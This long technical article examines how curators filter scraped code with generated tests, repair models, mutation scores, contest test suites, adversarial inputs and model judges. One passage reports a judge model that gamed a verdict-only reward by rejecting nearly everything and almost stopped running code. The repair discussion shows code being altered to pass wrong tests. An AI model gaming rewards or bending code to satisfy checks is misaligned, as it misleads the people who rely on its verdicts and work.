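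The 4.1-point gain from testing is hard to interpret because it combines two effects. The tests select functions, and a much larger model then rewrites the ones that fail. Ma and colleagues have no run that used only functions that passed without repair, so the effect of selection alone is unknown. The test generator was also trained on BigCodeBench's own tests. The researchers excluded the benchmark's functions from the training loss to prevent leakage, but the generator still learned what those tests tend to check, and the repair step changes code to pass similar checks. This could explain some of the gain on BigCodeBench, and it would fit the flat results on the other two benchmarks.

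### When the test is wrong and the code is right

Ma and colleagues also measured how often their generator's tests are right, by running them on solutions known to be correct.

| Benchmark | Tests that agree with a correct solution |
|---|---|
| MBPP | 84.2% |
| HumanEval | 80.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | 73.5% |
| DS-1000 | 66.7% |
| FullStackBench | 65.2% |

The generator does best on short textbook problems. On DS-1000 (data science) and FullStackBench (a wide range of programming work), which are closer to scraped code, about a third of the verdicts on correct code were wrong.

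Suppose a curator has 1,000 functions, 800 of them correct, and sends every function that fails its tests to a repair model. If correct functions fail 34.8% of the time, as the FullStackBench figure suggests, 278 of them go to the repair model. Even if the tests caught all 200 faulty functions, 58% of the functions sent for repair would be correct. If the tests caught only 14% of the faulty functions, the rate in the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, 91% of the functions sent for repair would be correct.

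Repairing correct code can be harmless if the model changes only something trivial. But the bug-fix model's prompt tells it to write code that passes all the tests, and the only way to pass a wrong test is to make the code wrong in the same way. For example, a correct `is_leap` would lose its century rule if a test asserted that 1900 is a leap year.

The paper's demonstration of the repair step looks like a case of this. The function reads a text file that lists pairs of images. One generated test adds a line that doesn't name a pair and checks that the function raises an error. The original function didn't raise one, so the test failed and the model added the error. The repaired function still logs "Skipping invalid line" immediately before raising the error. That message suggests that the code was at some stage supposed to skip bad lines and carry on, which is a reasonable way to load a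 large image collection. There was no basis for requiring an error instead. Charoosaei and colleagues found the same kind of assertion in many fault-enforcing tests, but here the code was changed to pass the test.

For filtering alone, it is safer to drop functions that fail and leave the rest unchanged. This loses some correct functions but doesn't create new faults. Repairing a failed function is easier to justify if people wrote the tests, or if a second check confirms that the function was wrong.

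### Specifications and proofs

A formal proof would cover every year, including 1900. In Lean, a programmer could state that for every year *y*,

`is_leap(y)` is true ⇔ 4 divides *y*, and either 100 does not divide *y* or 400 does.

No proof of this exists for the faulty function, because 1900 is a counterexample. A correct function has a short proof, which a small program can check in well under a second. Checking for such proofs would be close to an ideal filter for a curator.

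The formal statement is still an oracle, and somebody has to supply it. Barr and colleagues list three difficulties. Usually nobody has written a formal specification. If somebody has, it simplifies the real system and may leave out behaviour that matters. Its terms also may not match what the program prints or stores. Even a specification for sorting can leave out something important. A function that always returns an empty list meets the specification "the output is in ascending order", so the specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

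By 2026, language models could write long proofs that a checker accepts, so for short functions the proof is no longer the main obstacle. It was less clear whether models could write correct specifications. A model that sees only the faulty `is_leap` may well propose "true exactly when 4 divides *y*", prove it in a line, and have the checker accept it. This has the same flaw as the circular test, and the proof only confirms that the function applies the wrong rule to every year. Working from a description avoids the circularity, but the low fault-detection rates for tests that models write from descriptions suggest that they still misread or omit much of what a program is for. Nobody seems to have measured how often a model can recover the intended specification of an ordinary scraped function.

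Most scraped code is also hard to express in these terms. A proof about a Python function needs a formal account of Python and of any database, web service or library that the function calls. Small, pure functions that handle dates, text or numbers are the best candidates. Even for these, a curator would want to test each proposed specification on a few inputs with known answers before trusting it. For `is_leap`, the inputs would have to include a year like 1900.

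## Measuring how many wrong programs a test suite accepts

Even tests with trustworthy expected outputs accept some wrong programs. A curator needs to know how much of the kept code is wrong, which depends on the candidate programs as well as the tests.

### From error rates to the wrong share

Suppose a share *p* of the candidate programs is correct. Correct programs pass the tests at a rate *s* and wrong ones at a rate *f*, so *f* is the false-accept rate and 1 − *s* is the false-reject rate. Among the programs that the filter keeps, the wrong share is

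(1 − *p*)*f* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The numerator is the wrong programs that pass, and the denominator is everything that passes.

Suppose a test suite accepts 90% of correct programs (*s* = 0.9) and 20% of wrong ones (*f* = 0.2). If 600 of 1,000 candidates are correct, the suite keeps 540 correct programs and 80 wrong ones, so 13% of the kept programs are wrong. If only 200 are correct, the same suite keeps 180 correct programs and 160 wrong ones, so 47% of the kept programs are wrong.

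A result like "40% of accepted programs are wrong" therefore doesn't carry over from one collection to another. The rates *s* and *f* carry over better, although *f* also changes with the kind of mistakes in the collection. If *s* is 0.9 and at most 1% of accepted programs should be wrong, the suite can accept at most about 1.4% of wrong programs when *p* is 0.6, but only about 0.2% when *p* is 0.2. Nobody seems to know *p* for ordinary scraped functions.

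A filter can also reject many programs without reducing the share that are wrong. If correct and wrong programs pass at the same rate, *s* and *f* cancel out and the wrong share stays at 1 − *p*.

### What random tests show

Random inputs are the easiest kind to generate. Suppose a program gives the wrong output on a share *q* of all inputs. It passes *n* independent random tests with probability (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *q* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. So after *n* passes and no failures, a tester can be 95% confident that the program fails on less than about 3/*n* of inputs, which is about 1% for 300 passes.

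The faulty `is_leap` is wrong for three years in every 400, or 0.75% of the years 1 to 10,000. It passes a test on 20 random years from that range with probability 0.86. With 400 random years, the probability is 0.05, as the 3/*n* rule predicts.

The bound holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. A payroll system might receive only dates between 1950 and 2050, all of which `is_leap` handles correctly, so a million passes on payroll dates would not show whether it handles 1900 correctly. The probability that the program is correct is a different quantity from the bound, and it depends on *p*.

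Random tests quickly reject programs that fail on many inputs, but adding more tests is a slow way to catch the rest. For example, three wrong programs that fail on 50%, 5% and 0.1% of inputs pass twenty random tests with probabilities of about 0, 0.36 and 0.98, so the false-accept rate *f* averages 0.45. With 400 tests, the probabilities are about 0, 0 and 0.67, and *f* averages 0.22, so using twenty times as many tests only halves it.

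*Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found the same flattening on contest programs known to be wrong. A single random input caught about twice as many of these programs as a single input designed by a coding agent, probably because each designed input targets a particular mistake. As the sets grew, though, each further designed input added nearly six times as much as each further random one.

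### Coverage and mutation score

A curator can't measure *f* directly for an untested function, because nobody has labelled versions of it as right or wrong. Two substitute measures require only the program and its tests.

Coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests execute. Tests can't detect a bug in a line they never run, so low coverage is a good reason to distrust a suite. High coverage is much weaker evidence that a suite is good, since any call gives `is_leap` 100% coverage.

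Mutation testing, which is more demanding, runs the tests on many copies of the program, each with one small planted fault, such as `==` changed to `!=`. The mutation score is the share of copies that fail at least one test. Some changes can't be detected because they don't affect the program's behavior. For example, replacing `== 0` with `<= 0` in `is_leap` has no effect, because in Python the remainder after dividing by four is never negative.

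Tests on 2023 and 2024 would get a very high mutation score on the faulty `is_leap`, because they detect `!=` in place of `==`, 5 in place of 4, and 1 in place of 0. The tool can only alter existing code, so it can't test for the century rule that this function lacks. In the correct function, the tool would delete the century rule as one of its planted faults, and the tests would miss it. The mutation score would therefore reveal the weak tests only if the curator already had the correct function.

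Researchers have argued for years about how well either measure predicts fault detection. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, measured how well test suites for large Java programs detected planted faults. Suites with more coverage detected more faults, partly because they contained more tests. Among suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and fault detection was low to moderate. A post of the same title on the software-research blog Never Work in Theory (2021) concludes that the number of tests accounts for most of the predictive value.

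That may not hold for tests that language models write. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen had 11 models write about 101,000 tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs, some from the buggy version of each method and some from the fixed version. For tests written from the fixed version, the correlation between coverage and real bugs detected was below 0.5 across all suites and typically below 0.2 among suites from a single model. Suite size hardly mattered. Coverage and mutation scores were more useful for comparing models, with a correlation of 0.82 between a model's average branch coverage and its average mutation score.

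The study is more discouraging for a curator, who has to allow for faulty code. Mutation testing needs a suite that passes on the original program, so if that program has a bug, the tester must again discard the tests that reveal it. Zhao and colleagues therefore didn't apply mutation testing to the buggy versions.

*Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) reports an even lower correlation between line coverage and mutation score, 0.11. Nearly all the suites had close to 100% coverage, so coverage varied too little to predict much. Suites with more test functions tended to have slightly lower mutation scores, with a correlation of −0.31. A coverage threshold like MultiPL-T's 90% is therefore useful as a minimum, but meeting it reveals little about how many wrong programs a suite accepts.

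Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) instead proposed a method for estimating the probability that a suite meeting a given goal, such as full coverage, detects a given fault. This probability is closer to the quantity in the formula, but the fault must be known first.

### Error rates on contest programs

For contest programs, researchers can compare a new test suite's results with the official verdicts. Those verdicts come from the problem setters' hidden tests, which have gaps, but they are the closest thing to true labels available in large numbers.

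The early figures date from 2022, when DeepMind researchers built CodeContests, a dataset of about 13,000 contest problems, to train their model AlphaCode. For each of several datasets, they took 50 problems that a small version of the model had apparently solved and checked one passing solution to each by hand. They found that 30% of the solutions were wrong on HumanEval and 60% on APPS, another collection of programming problems. On CodeContests, 62% were wrong with the original tests and 4% after the researchers had added tests by randomly changing existing inputs and dropped problems with too few tests.

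Samples of 50 give only rough figures. If 15 of the 50 programs are wrong, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 44%. These figures are also wrong shares, the fraction of accepted programs that are wrong. A false-accept rate is the fraction of wrong programs that the suite accepts, and it can be much lower when few candidates are correct. The researchers drew up to 10,000 attempts per problem for APPS and up to a million for CodeContests, and probably very few of those were correct. If one attempt in 1,000 is correct and always passes, a suite that accepts 0.15% of the wrong attempts has a wrong share of 60%.

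He, Choi and colleagues (2025) did a larger comparison in *HARDTESTGEN*. They wrote new tests for 26,600 contest problems and released them as the HardTests dataset. To evaluate it, they collected programs by language models and human contestants that had official verdicts, and ran them against their own tests, those in CodeContests, and those in TACO, an older dataset whose test inputs a language model wrote directly. The table gives averages over four levels of difficulty.

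| Who wrote the programs | Wrong share among accepted: TACO | CodeContests | HardTests | Correct programs rejected: TACO | CodeContests | HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 39% | 48% | 21% | 21% | 14% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 30% | 38% | 18% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 15% | 7% | 25% | 11% | 4% |
| Human contestants | 19% | 22% | 21% | 19% | 14% | 7% |

With the same TACO tests, the wrong share is 39% for a weak model and 12% for a stronger one. He, Choi and colleagues attribute such differences to weaker programmers writing more programs that are right but slow. Judging by the formula, a second reason may be that a weak model gets fewer problems right in the first place. On the hardest problems, where Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rarely succeeds, the wrong share was 82% with TACO's tests and 44% with HardTests.

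The last row is the most relevant to scraped code, since people wrote those programs. Here the newer tests barely changed the wrong share, but they rejected far fewer correct programs. Human mistakes may be harder to trigger than a small model's, or HardTests may suit the kind of errors models make. The study doesn't show which explanation is right.

*CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the tests in CodeContests with new ones and checked both sets against 1.72 million labelled submissions. The submissions covered 10,166 problems, with up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect submissions for each, so *s* and *f* were measured separately for every problem. This took more than 300 million program runs on 25,000 processor cores.

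On more than 4,000 problems, the old tests rejected at least 90% of the wrong submissions but also at least 90% of the correct ones. With *s* = *f* = 0.1, filtering with such a suite leaves the share of wrong programs unchanged. Wang and colleagues attribute the rejection of correct submissions to invalid test inputs and to problems with several right answers, for which the dataset accepted only one. The new tests roughly doubled the number of problems on which a suite classified at least 90% of the correct submissions and at least 90% of the wrong ones correctly. Even a version with 25 tests per problem beat the old suites, which averaged 101.

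### Wrong or merely slow

Contest problems set a time limit, and the tables above count programs that give the right answer too late as wrong. He, Choi and colleagues found that 14.9% of the incorrect human programs failed by exceeding the time limit, compared with 30.0% of the incorrect programs from the three models.

Some widely quoted numbers change when wrong programs are counted separately from slow ones. *HARDTESTGEN* repeats a figure of 46% for CodeContests and describes it as the share of programs that are correct but too slow. In the 2022 hand check, 46% was the combined share of wrong and slow programs, and only 4% were wrong. The dataset's tests would therefore look adequate to a curator who wants correct code but not to one who wants fast code.

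Slow programs are also harder to catch. In *HARDTESTGEN*'s example, the task is to add up the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A simple program walks each path separately. On a random tree of 100,000 nodes, it needs roughly a million steps because the paths are short, but if the nodes form a single chain, it needs about five billion. Random testing will almost never produce a chain, so the program passes.

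Test inputs written by models have also been worse at catching slow programs than incorrect ones. In *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025), tests by GPT-4.1 exposed 42.0% of the programs that gave wrong answers but 20.9% of those that ran too long. Newer models presumably do better on both.

Slow programs are often acceptable in ordinary scraped code, such as a script that takes quadratic time to print 40 staff rosters. A curator filtering for correctness should therefore set generous time limits and keep the largest inputs for a separate check.

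### How stronger tests are built

For each of the stronger suites, a language model writes a program that generates inputs, another program checks that the inputs are valid, and the expected outputs come from solutions that people have already submitted.

**Input generators.** A model can't type out a graph with a million vertices, but it can write a short program that creates one. For each problem, He, Choi and colleagues used about ten small inputs that the model wrote directly and up to two kinds of generator, ordinary and adversarial. Ordinary generators usually draw random values within the stated limits. If the answers fall into categories, such as "Yes" and "No", they instead produce inputs for each category. Otherwise, nearly every random input may have the answer "No", and a program that always prints "No" would pass. For the adversarial generators, the model describes plausible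 flawed solutions, works out where they would fail, and then writes code to create those cases.

`is_leap` shows why the last kind matters. Suppose a wrong program treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. A random year exposes this bug 0.75% of the time. Separate generators for leap and ordinary years barely help, since only about 1% of ordinary years expose it. A model that comes up with this flawed solution will generate century years, and three-quarters of those expose the bug.

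*HARDTESTGEN* measured what each kind of test input added. For programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the tests accepted 58% of wrong programs with only the directly written inputs, 35% with random or category generators added, and 21% with the adversarial ones as well. The share of correct programs accepted barely changed, from 92.3% to 91.7%.

A test is invalid if its input breaks the problem's rules, because even a correct program may fail it. For example, if a problem promises a graph without cycles, a correct program may crash or loop forever on a graph with one. Wang and colleagues checked the 1.18 million generated tests in the original CodeContests and found that only 67.1% were valid. In their system, one agent writes the input generator and another writes a validator, a small program that reads an input and reports which rule it breaks. The first agent uses those reports to correct its generator.

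Validators can be wrong too. Wang and colleagues ran each validator on the sample inputs from the problem statement, which must be valid, and sent it back for revision if it rejected any. This catches validators that are too strict. They had no automatic way to catch a validator that overlooks a rule, so some invalid tests remain.

To get expected outputs, He, Choi and colleagues ran up to eight human solutions per problem and kept the tests if two solutions agreed on more than 90% of the inputs. Where no human solutions exist, the majority output of model-written solutions can be used instead, though this is less accurate. *X-Coder* (2026) had a model write eight solutions to problems with known answers, and the majority output was wrong in 5.27% of cases. About a quarter of the HardTests problems have more than one acceptable output, so the suite also needs a checker, a program that decides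 whether an answer is valid instead of comparing it with a stored one.

This recipe needs a precise problem statement and several independent solutions, which most scraped functions lack.

People wrote adversarial tests long before models did. On the contest site Codeforces, a contestant can "hack" a rival's submission that has already passed the tests by finding a valid input on which it fails. Contestants gain points for successful hacks and lose points for failed attempts. *Codehacks* (Hort and Moonen, 2025) collects records of about a million attempts, of which 393,382 succeeded. In roughly three-quarters of the successful hacks the program gave a wrong answer, and in about a fifth it exceeded the time limit.

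The success rate of about 40% shows that a motivated reader can still find wrong programs that pass careful hidden tests. It isn't an error rate for Codeforces, because hackers pick programs that look suspicious. About 15% of all attempts used an invalid input, even though contestants had points at stake, which is another reason to use validators.

The published dataset has 288,617 hacks for 5,578 problems. Codeforces abbreviates long inputs, so Hort and Moonen left out more than 100,000 successful hacks. Many of these probably made slow programs time out, so the dataset is better suited to finding wrong answers than slow programs. *CodeHacker* (2026) describes a system that automates hacking, and its evaluation uses refined validators and checkers because weak ones had caused false verdicts.

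### Agents that audit accepted programs

If hidden tests miss bugs, contest datasets label some wrong programs as "correct". Hort and Moonen cite an audit of the Japanese contest site AtCoder that ran random tests on 541,552 accepted solutions and found wrong ones in 43.1% of 939 problems. This is a share of problems, and one wrong solution among hundreds is enough for a problem to count.

Xie and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong. They took 106 AtCoder problems and up to 200 accepted C++ submissions for each, or 20,375 submissions in total. For each problem, a coding agent read the statement and one human solution, then wrote up to 50 inputs. It never saw the official tests or the submissions it was auditing.

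A disagreement with the expected output wasn't enough to count as a bug. The researchers took the expected output from eight accepted solutions, used slow but simple brute-force programs to settle disputes, and required a validator to accept the input. Using OpenAI's agent Codex, they started with 746 suspicious submissions:

- They removed 10 that the official tests also caught as too slow, and 7 whose failures they couldn't reproduce.
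- They withdrew 125 more because a larger sample of accepted programs sided with the suspect. All but two of these came from a single problem, on which the eight reference solutions were the odd ones out.
- They dropped 15 in which the outputs differed only by rounding.

This left 589 certified bugs, or 2.9% of the accepted submissions, spread over 74 of the 106 problems. Of these, 545 were wrong answers and 44 were crashes. The researchers excluded slow programs because nobody can now tell whether the problem setters meant to allow them. Four other agents found 317 more bugs under the same checks, bringing the total to 906, or 4.4%. People reviewed a sample of 203 findings and overturned none.

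These figures are minimums for the sample, not an estimate for the whole site. The submissions were the first 200 for each problem and cover about 9% of the accepted C++ programs. The share of wrong programs is still small compared with the results for HardTests or APPS, because AtCoder's problem setters write thorough tests and its contestants are good.

The agents' tests complement the official ones but don't replace them. The researchers reran the official tests on 26,682 submissions that AtCoder had rejected, leaving out time-limit failures, and the tests caught 93.6%. The agents' suites caught between 91.9% and 93.2%, while the same number of random inputs caught 10.9 percentage points fewer than the official tests. Codex's tests missed 1,136 rejected programs that the official tests caught.

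For new problems, a scraper usually gets only the sample tests printed in the statement. Xie and colleagues checked how well these samples catch wrong programs on 41 Codeforces problems from 2026. Language models wrote 596 programs that passed all the samples, and further tests showed that at least 63 of them (about 11%) were wrong. Fifty inputs written by an agent caught 95% of those 63 on average, while tests made with the CodeContests+ method caught 81%. The 95% and 81% count only wrong programs that at least one method found, so the true rates are lower if all the methods missed some.

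Much of the agents' advantage comes from being able to run code. In a separate comparison with one underlying model, an agent that could run its generators and look at the results caught 90.3% of the known wrong programs. The same model caught 66.5% when it had to write its tests in a single reply, without checking whether its inputs were valid.

### What stronger tests cost in correct programs

Adding tests can only lower the number of wrong programs that pass, but it also lowers the number of correct programs that pass. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues at Meta measured both effects in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026). They had a model write input generators for CodeContests problems and took the expected outputs from human solutions that agreed with each other.

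On 257 problems, the new tests reduced the average share of wrong submissions that passed from 8.27% to 2.11%. They also reduced the average share of correct submissions that passed from 99.99% to 89.98%. The 99.99% is so high because the researchers had already discarded supposedly correct programs that failed the original tests. With *p* = 0.2, the formula gives the share of accepted programs that are wrong as about 25% before the new tests and 9% after. When there are plenty of candidates, this improvement is worth losing a tenth of the correct programs.

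The averages hide large differences between problems. Before the new tests, the median false-accept rate was only 0.6%, but 81 of the 257 problems had a rate above 5%. A minority of problems with poor tests therefore caused most of the false accepts. A curator who can measure each problem separately gains more by repairing or dropping those problems than by adding a few tests to every problem. The new tests reduced the number of problems above 5% from 81 to 27.

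Chambon and colleagues examined individual problems to find out why fewer "correct" programs passed the new tests. On one problem, the new tests cut the false-accept rate from 33% to zero and rejected three supposedly correct programs, which turned out to be faulty. On another, 88% of the correct programs failed, mostly because the inputs were so large that the programs ran out of time. On a third, about half failed on an input that broke the problem's rules.

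Their filter first removes a new test if more than 20% of the correct programs time out on it, or if more than 40% crash or give a different answer, up to a limit on removals per problem. It then drops the problem if more than 25% of the correct programs still fail or more than 5% of the wrong ones still pass. Chambon and colleagues chose these thresholds by looking at cases, and they warn against making them much stricter. Dropping every problem where the new tests cause trouble would leave mostly problems whose old tests were already good enough, with few of the edge cases where programs go subtly wrong.

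## Which wrong programs get through

A wrong program passes its tests either because no test input triggers the fault or because one does but the output doesn't show it. Different kinds of fault go undetected in different ways, so a check that finds one kind may be useless against another.

### What the surviving faults look like

An edge case is an input at the limit of what a program accepts, such as zero, an empty list or the largest allowed number. This function should return a product's special price if it has one and its normal price otherwise.

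```python
def final_price(price, special_price=None):
    return special_price or price
```

Python treats 0 as false, so a program that checks for a special price by its truth value charges full price when the special price is 0. It still passes tests with a special price of 5 and with no special price. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same mistake in a program that had passed every official test of a USA Computing Olympiad (USACO) contest. The program used zero to mean "no minimum", although zero was also a legal minimum. Arbiter, a model the researchers had trained to break programs, exposed the fault with a 14-byte input.

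Other faults need an unlikely combination of ordinary values.

```python
def any_two_equal(a, b, c):
    return a == b or b == c
```

This function never compares `a` with `c`. On random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, it is wrong about once in 1,000 calls, so a short run of random tests will almost always miss the fault. A person reading the code can find the missing comparison in seconds.

Some faults appear only at scale, as in this line from a binary search in Java.

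```java
int middle = (low + high) / 2;
```

In Java, a binary search that adds the low and high positions to find the midpoint can fail on arrays with more than about 1.07 billion elements. The sum can exceed the `int` limit of about 2.1 billion and overflow, giving a negative position. Joshua Bloch, who wrote the binary search in Java's standard library, reported in 2006 that it had contained this bug for about nine years.

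Large inputs can also make a correct program too slow. Arbiter broke another accepted USACO program that ended with a loop of n² steps, where n was the size of the largest group of identical cows. Arbiter first ran 2,000 small random cases and found no wrong answer. It then put all 200,000 cows in one group, which made the loop run 40 billion times.

Faults in the use of state depend on what happened before a call.

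```python
def add_name(name, names=[]):
    names.append(name)
    return names
```

When a Python function has a list as a default argument, Python creates that list once, when it defines the function, so every call without a list adds to the same one. A test that calls `add_name("Ana")` once will pass, but a second call, `add_name("Ben")`, returns both names. Pylint warns about this, but a file of ten statements with one such warning would still pass SwallowCode's filter. Faults in concurrent code are harder to trigger. If two threads read a bank balance at the same moment and each writes back its own result, one withdrawal is lost, but a test may run thousands of times before this happens.

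A security flaw can sit in code that does exactly what the user asked for.

```java
Object entry = new Yaml().load(text);
```

This line uses a Java library called SnakeYAML to read an uploaded file in YAML, a text format for settings and data. By default, the library also creates objects from Java classes named in the file, which an attacker can exploit. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that used this call when it rebuilt an import service. The service passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests. The agent had written 33 checks of its own but did not notice the problem.

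Finally, code may do something other than what its comment says.

```python
def latest(dates):
    """Return the latest date in the list."""
    return dates[-1]
```

A function whose docstring promises the latest date in a list may instead return the last one, which is the latest only if the list is in order. People tend to write tests with dates in order, so the function is likely to pass. The original program may work correctly because every caller sorts the list first, but a model trained on the function and its docstring still learns that the code implements the docstring.

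These kinds overlap, and nobody seems to have counted them in ordinary scraped code. Arbiter's successful attacks give a rough idea for contest programs. Depending on the benchmark, 65% to 77% of these attacks produced a wrong answer and 12% to 30% made the program run too long. Between 66% and 89% of Arbiter's valid inputs were smaller than a kilobyte, so a curator can find many surviving faults with small, well-chosen inputs. But 7% to 24% were at least a megabyte, and small inputs would miss most of the faults that these large ones expose.

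### Asking a model to break the program

Several benchmarks consist of wrong programs that passed at least some tests. A model receives the problem statement and the program, and must produce a legal input on which the program fails. The answer is easy to check by running the program and a correct solution on the same input.

Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, built a benchmark called REFUTE from 324 wrong Codeforces submissions, each to a different problem. They preferred submissions that other contestants had hacked, and the median submission passed 17 tests before it failed. To remove easy cases, they had a model write a random input generator from the problem statement alone, ran it for up to a minute, and dropped the 14% of programs that failed on its inputs. OpenAI's o3-mini solved nearly half of the problems from scratch but found a failing input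 for only about 9% of the wrong programs, and showing it a correct solution barely helped.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Problem Solving* that only 42 of REFUTE's programs had passed all the standard tests, so a curator with the full test suite would have rejected the rest.

TestCase-Eval, the benchmark from *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, has 100,000 wrong submissions to 500 Codeforces problems. In the general task, a model is given only the problem and writes a set of inputs to catch as many wrong programs as possible. In the targeted task, it is given a particular wrong program and writes one input to make it fail. The best model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, caught 95.7% of the wrong programs with 20 general inputs but only 43.8% with a single targeted input. Two human experts, who worked on a sample of 20 problems, scored 97.2% on the general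 task and 93.3% on the targeted one. The general task, on which the model nearly matched the experts, is closer to a curator's job.

Xu and colleagues then made a harder test, UOJ-Bench, from the Universal Online Judge, a Chinese contest site. Users can hack accepted programs there, as on Codeforces. The site adds each successful hack to the problem's tests and judges all the accepted programs again. The benchmark's hard set has 1,046 programs that passed the standard tests before a user broke them. Google's Gemini 3 Pro broke 44.2% of them in one attempt. With up to 100 attempts per program, it broke 93 of a sample of 100.

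Four months later, Deng and colleagues ran newer models on the same 1,046 programs.

| Wrong programs | Model | Share broken in one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| REFUTE, 324 programs | o3-mini | About 9% |
| TestCase-Eval, one targeted input | Qwen3-32B | 43.8% |
| UOJ-Bench, hard set | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.2% |
| UOJ-Bench, hard set | Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.1% |
| UOJ-Bench, hard set | GPT-5.5 | 77.0% |

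Rows for different benchmarks aren't comparable, but the last three rows use the same programs and show how quickly the 2025 scores went out of date. Stronger models have appeared since GPT-5.5, so 77% probably underestimates what is now possible. Models can also find faults that nobody had reported. Xu and colleagues had one attack 5,060 programs with full scores, and it broke more than 10% of them, though the researchers had deliberately oversampled problems with a history of hacks.

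Breaking a program and repairing it are partly separate skills. On 216 programs where Xu and colleagues tested both, Gemini 3 Pro repaired 42 that it couldn't break and broke 37 that it couldn't repair. They suggest that a model may apply a familiar patch without working out when the fault occurs, such as changing `(a - b) % m` to `(a - b + m) % m`, which in C++ prevents a negative result when `a` is smaller than `b`. A model that rewrites scraped code may therefore fix faults that it can't demonstrate, but in those cases a curator can't ask it for proof that the original was wrong.

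### Asking a model for a verdict

Asking a model whether a program is correct takes fewer resources, but it worked badly in 2024. In *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) collected model-written programs that were wrong but passed a weak check, such as at least 10% of the HumanEval+ tests. Some of the faults were obvious. For example, one function was meant to check whether any two strings in a list have the same length, but it compared each string with itself.

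The researchers mixed these programs with an equal number of correct ones and tested whether models could tell them apart. Most models were right about 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and they were biased towards calling programs correct. GPT-4 was right about 80% of the time. When asked what a wrong program would output, models often gave the output of the correct version. They seem to have inferred what the code was for and answered from that instead of following the code closely, which is also how people miss such bugs.

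The judges of 2026 are much better. Deng and colleagues built a test of 900 programs for USACO problems, a third of them correct, written by five models and five people. On the harder problems, GPT-5.5 judged 90.8% of the programs correctly. About 9% of the programs it accepted were wrong, and it rejected about 20% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8 let through a similar share of wrong programs but rejected 32% of the correct ones.

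Faults that have survived a good test suite are harder to catch. On UOJ-Bench's hard set, GPT-5.5 wrongly accepted about 10% of the programs and Claude Opus 4.8 about 24%. Suppose 1,000 programs pass a curator's tests and 100 of them are wrong. A judge that accepts 10% of the wrong programs and 80% of the correct ones keeps 10 wrong programs and 720 correct ones. The wrong share falls from 10% to about 1.4%, which is well worth losing a fifth of the good code if the curator has plenty of candidates.

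The cost of judging programs is no longer much of an obstacle for small collections. At list prices, output tokens cost about $0.29 per program with GPT-5.5 and less than half a cent with Arbiter, a 35-billion-parameter model. For a million programs, that comes to about $290,000 with GPT-5.5 and $4,500 with Arbiter, before the cost of input tokens and running the code. However, about 17% of the programs Arbiter accepted on the harder USACO problems were wrong.

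A verdict without evidence is hard to trust, though, because a model can give one without checking the program. Deng and colleagues tried training a judge with a reward for correct verdicts alone. Since 85% of the training programs were wrong, the model could earn most of the reward by rejecting nearly everything. It almost stopped running code, and its accuracy on separate test programs stayed below 60%. They then gave most of the reward for a rejection only if the model supplied an input that broke the program. A curator can also ask for a failing input as proof that a program is wrong, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the program is correct.

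The larger problem for scraped code is that all these judges had a complete problem statement, which most scraped files lack. Nobody appears to have measured how much less accurate judges are without one.

### Bugs from real projects

Contest programs take one input at a time, so studying them reveals little about faults involving state, databases or several threads. They are also mostly in one language. In REFUTE, 317 of the 324 programs are in C++.

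Collections of real bugs fill part of this gap. The best known is Defects4J, which Just, Jalali and Ernst published in 2014 with 357 bugs from five open-source Java projects, and which has since grown to more than 800. Each entry pairs a project's faulty and fixed versions and includes at least one test that fails before the fix and passes after it. The faulty code had entered the project's main history, so any tests and reviews the developers had at the time did not keep it out.

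Defects4J is good evidence that well-run projects with many tests still contain bugs, and a fair way to compare tools that write tests. But it can't show how common bugs are in scraped code, because it contains only code that was wrong. It also includes a bug only if somebody noticed it, fixed it and could reproduce it with a test. A crash meets those conditions more easily than a race between two threads or a report that has been slightly wrong for years. An unmaintained project contributes no fixes, however many bugs it has.

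### Code that works and can be attacked

Benchmarks of insecure code also start from real vulnerabilities. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) began with more than 20,000 changes that fixed a vulnerability in an open-source project. For each, they went back to the version before the fix, removed the feature that contained the flaw, and asked a coding agent to write it again from a description of what it should do. Their benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 such tasks in Python. Wu and colleagues built a similar benchmark, LSCBench, with 450 tasks in seven languages. Both benchmarks run separate hidden tests for function and security on the resulting code.

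| Benchmark | Agent | Working | Working and secure | Working programs that are insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes | SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| LSCBench | Codex with GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% |
| LSCBench, with a reminder about security | Codex with GPT-5.6-Sol | 87.6% | 46.2% | 47% |

In BaxBench (2025), a benchmark in which models write the server side of small web applications, expert-written attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that worked.

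These shares are far too high for code in general, because every task comes from a place where a developer had already made a dangerous mistake, and some code, such as a function that sorts a list, has little to attack. The benchmarks are more informative about filters than about agents. Both include a task only if the original vulnerable code passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, so a filter that relied on the functional tests would have accepted that code every time. In SusVibes, people wrote the vulnerable code, and a task has 67 functional tests on average.

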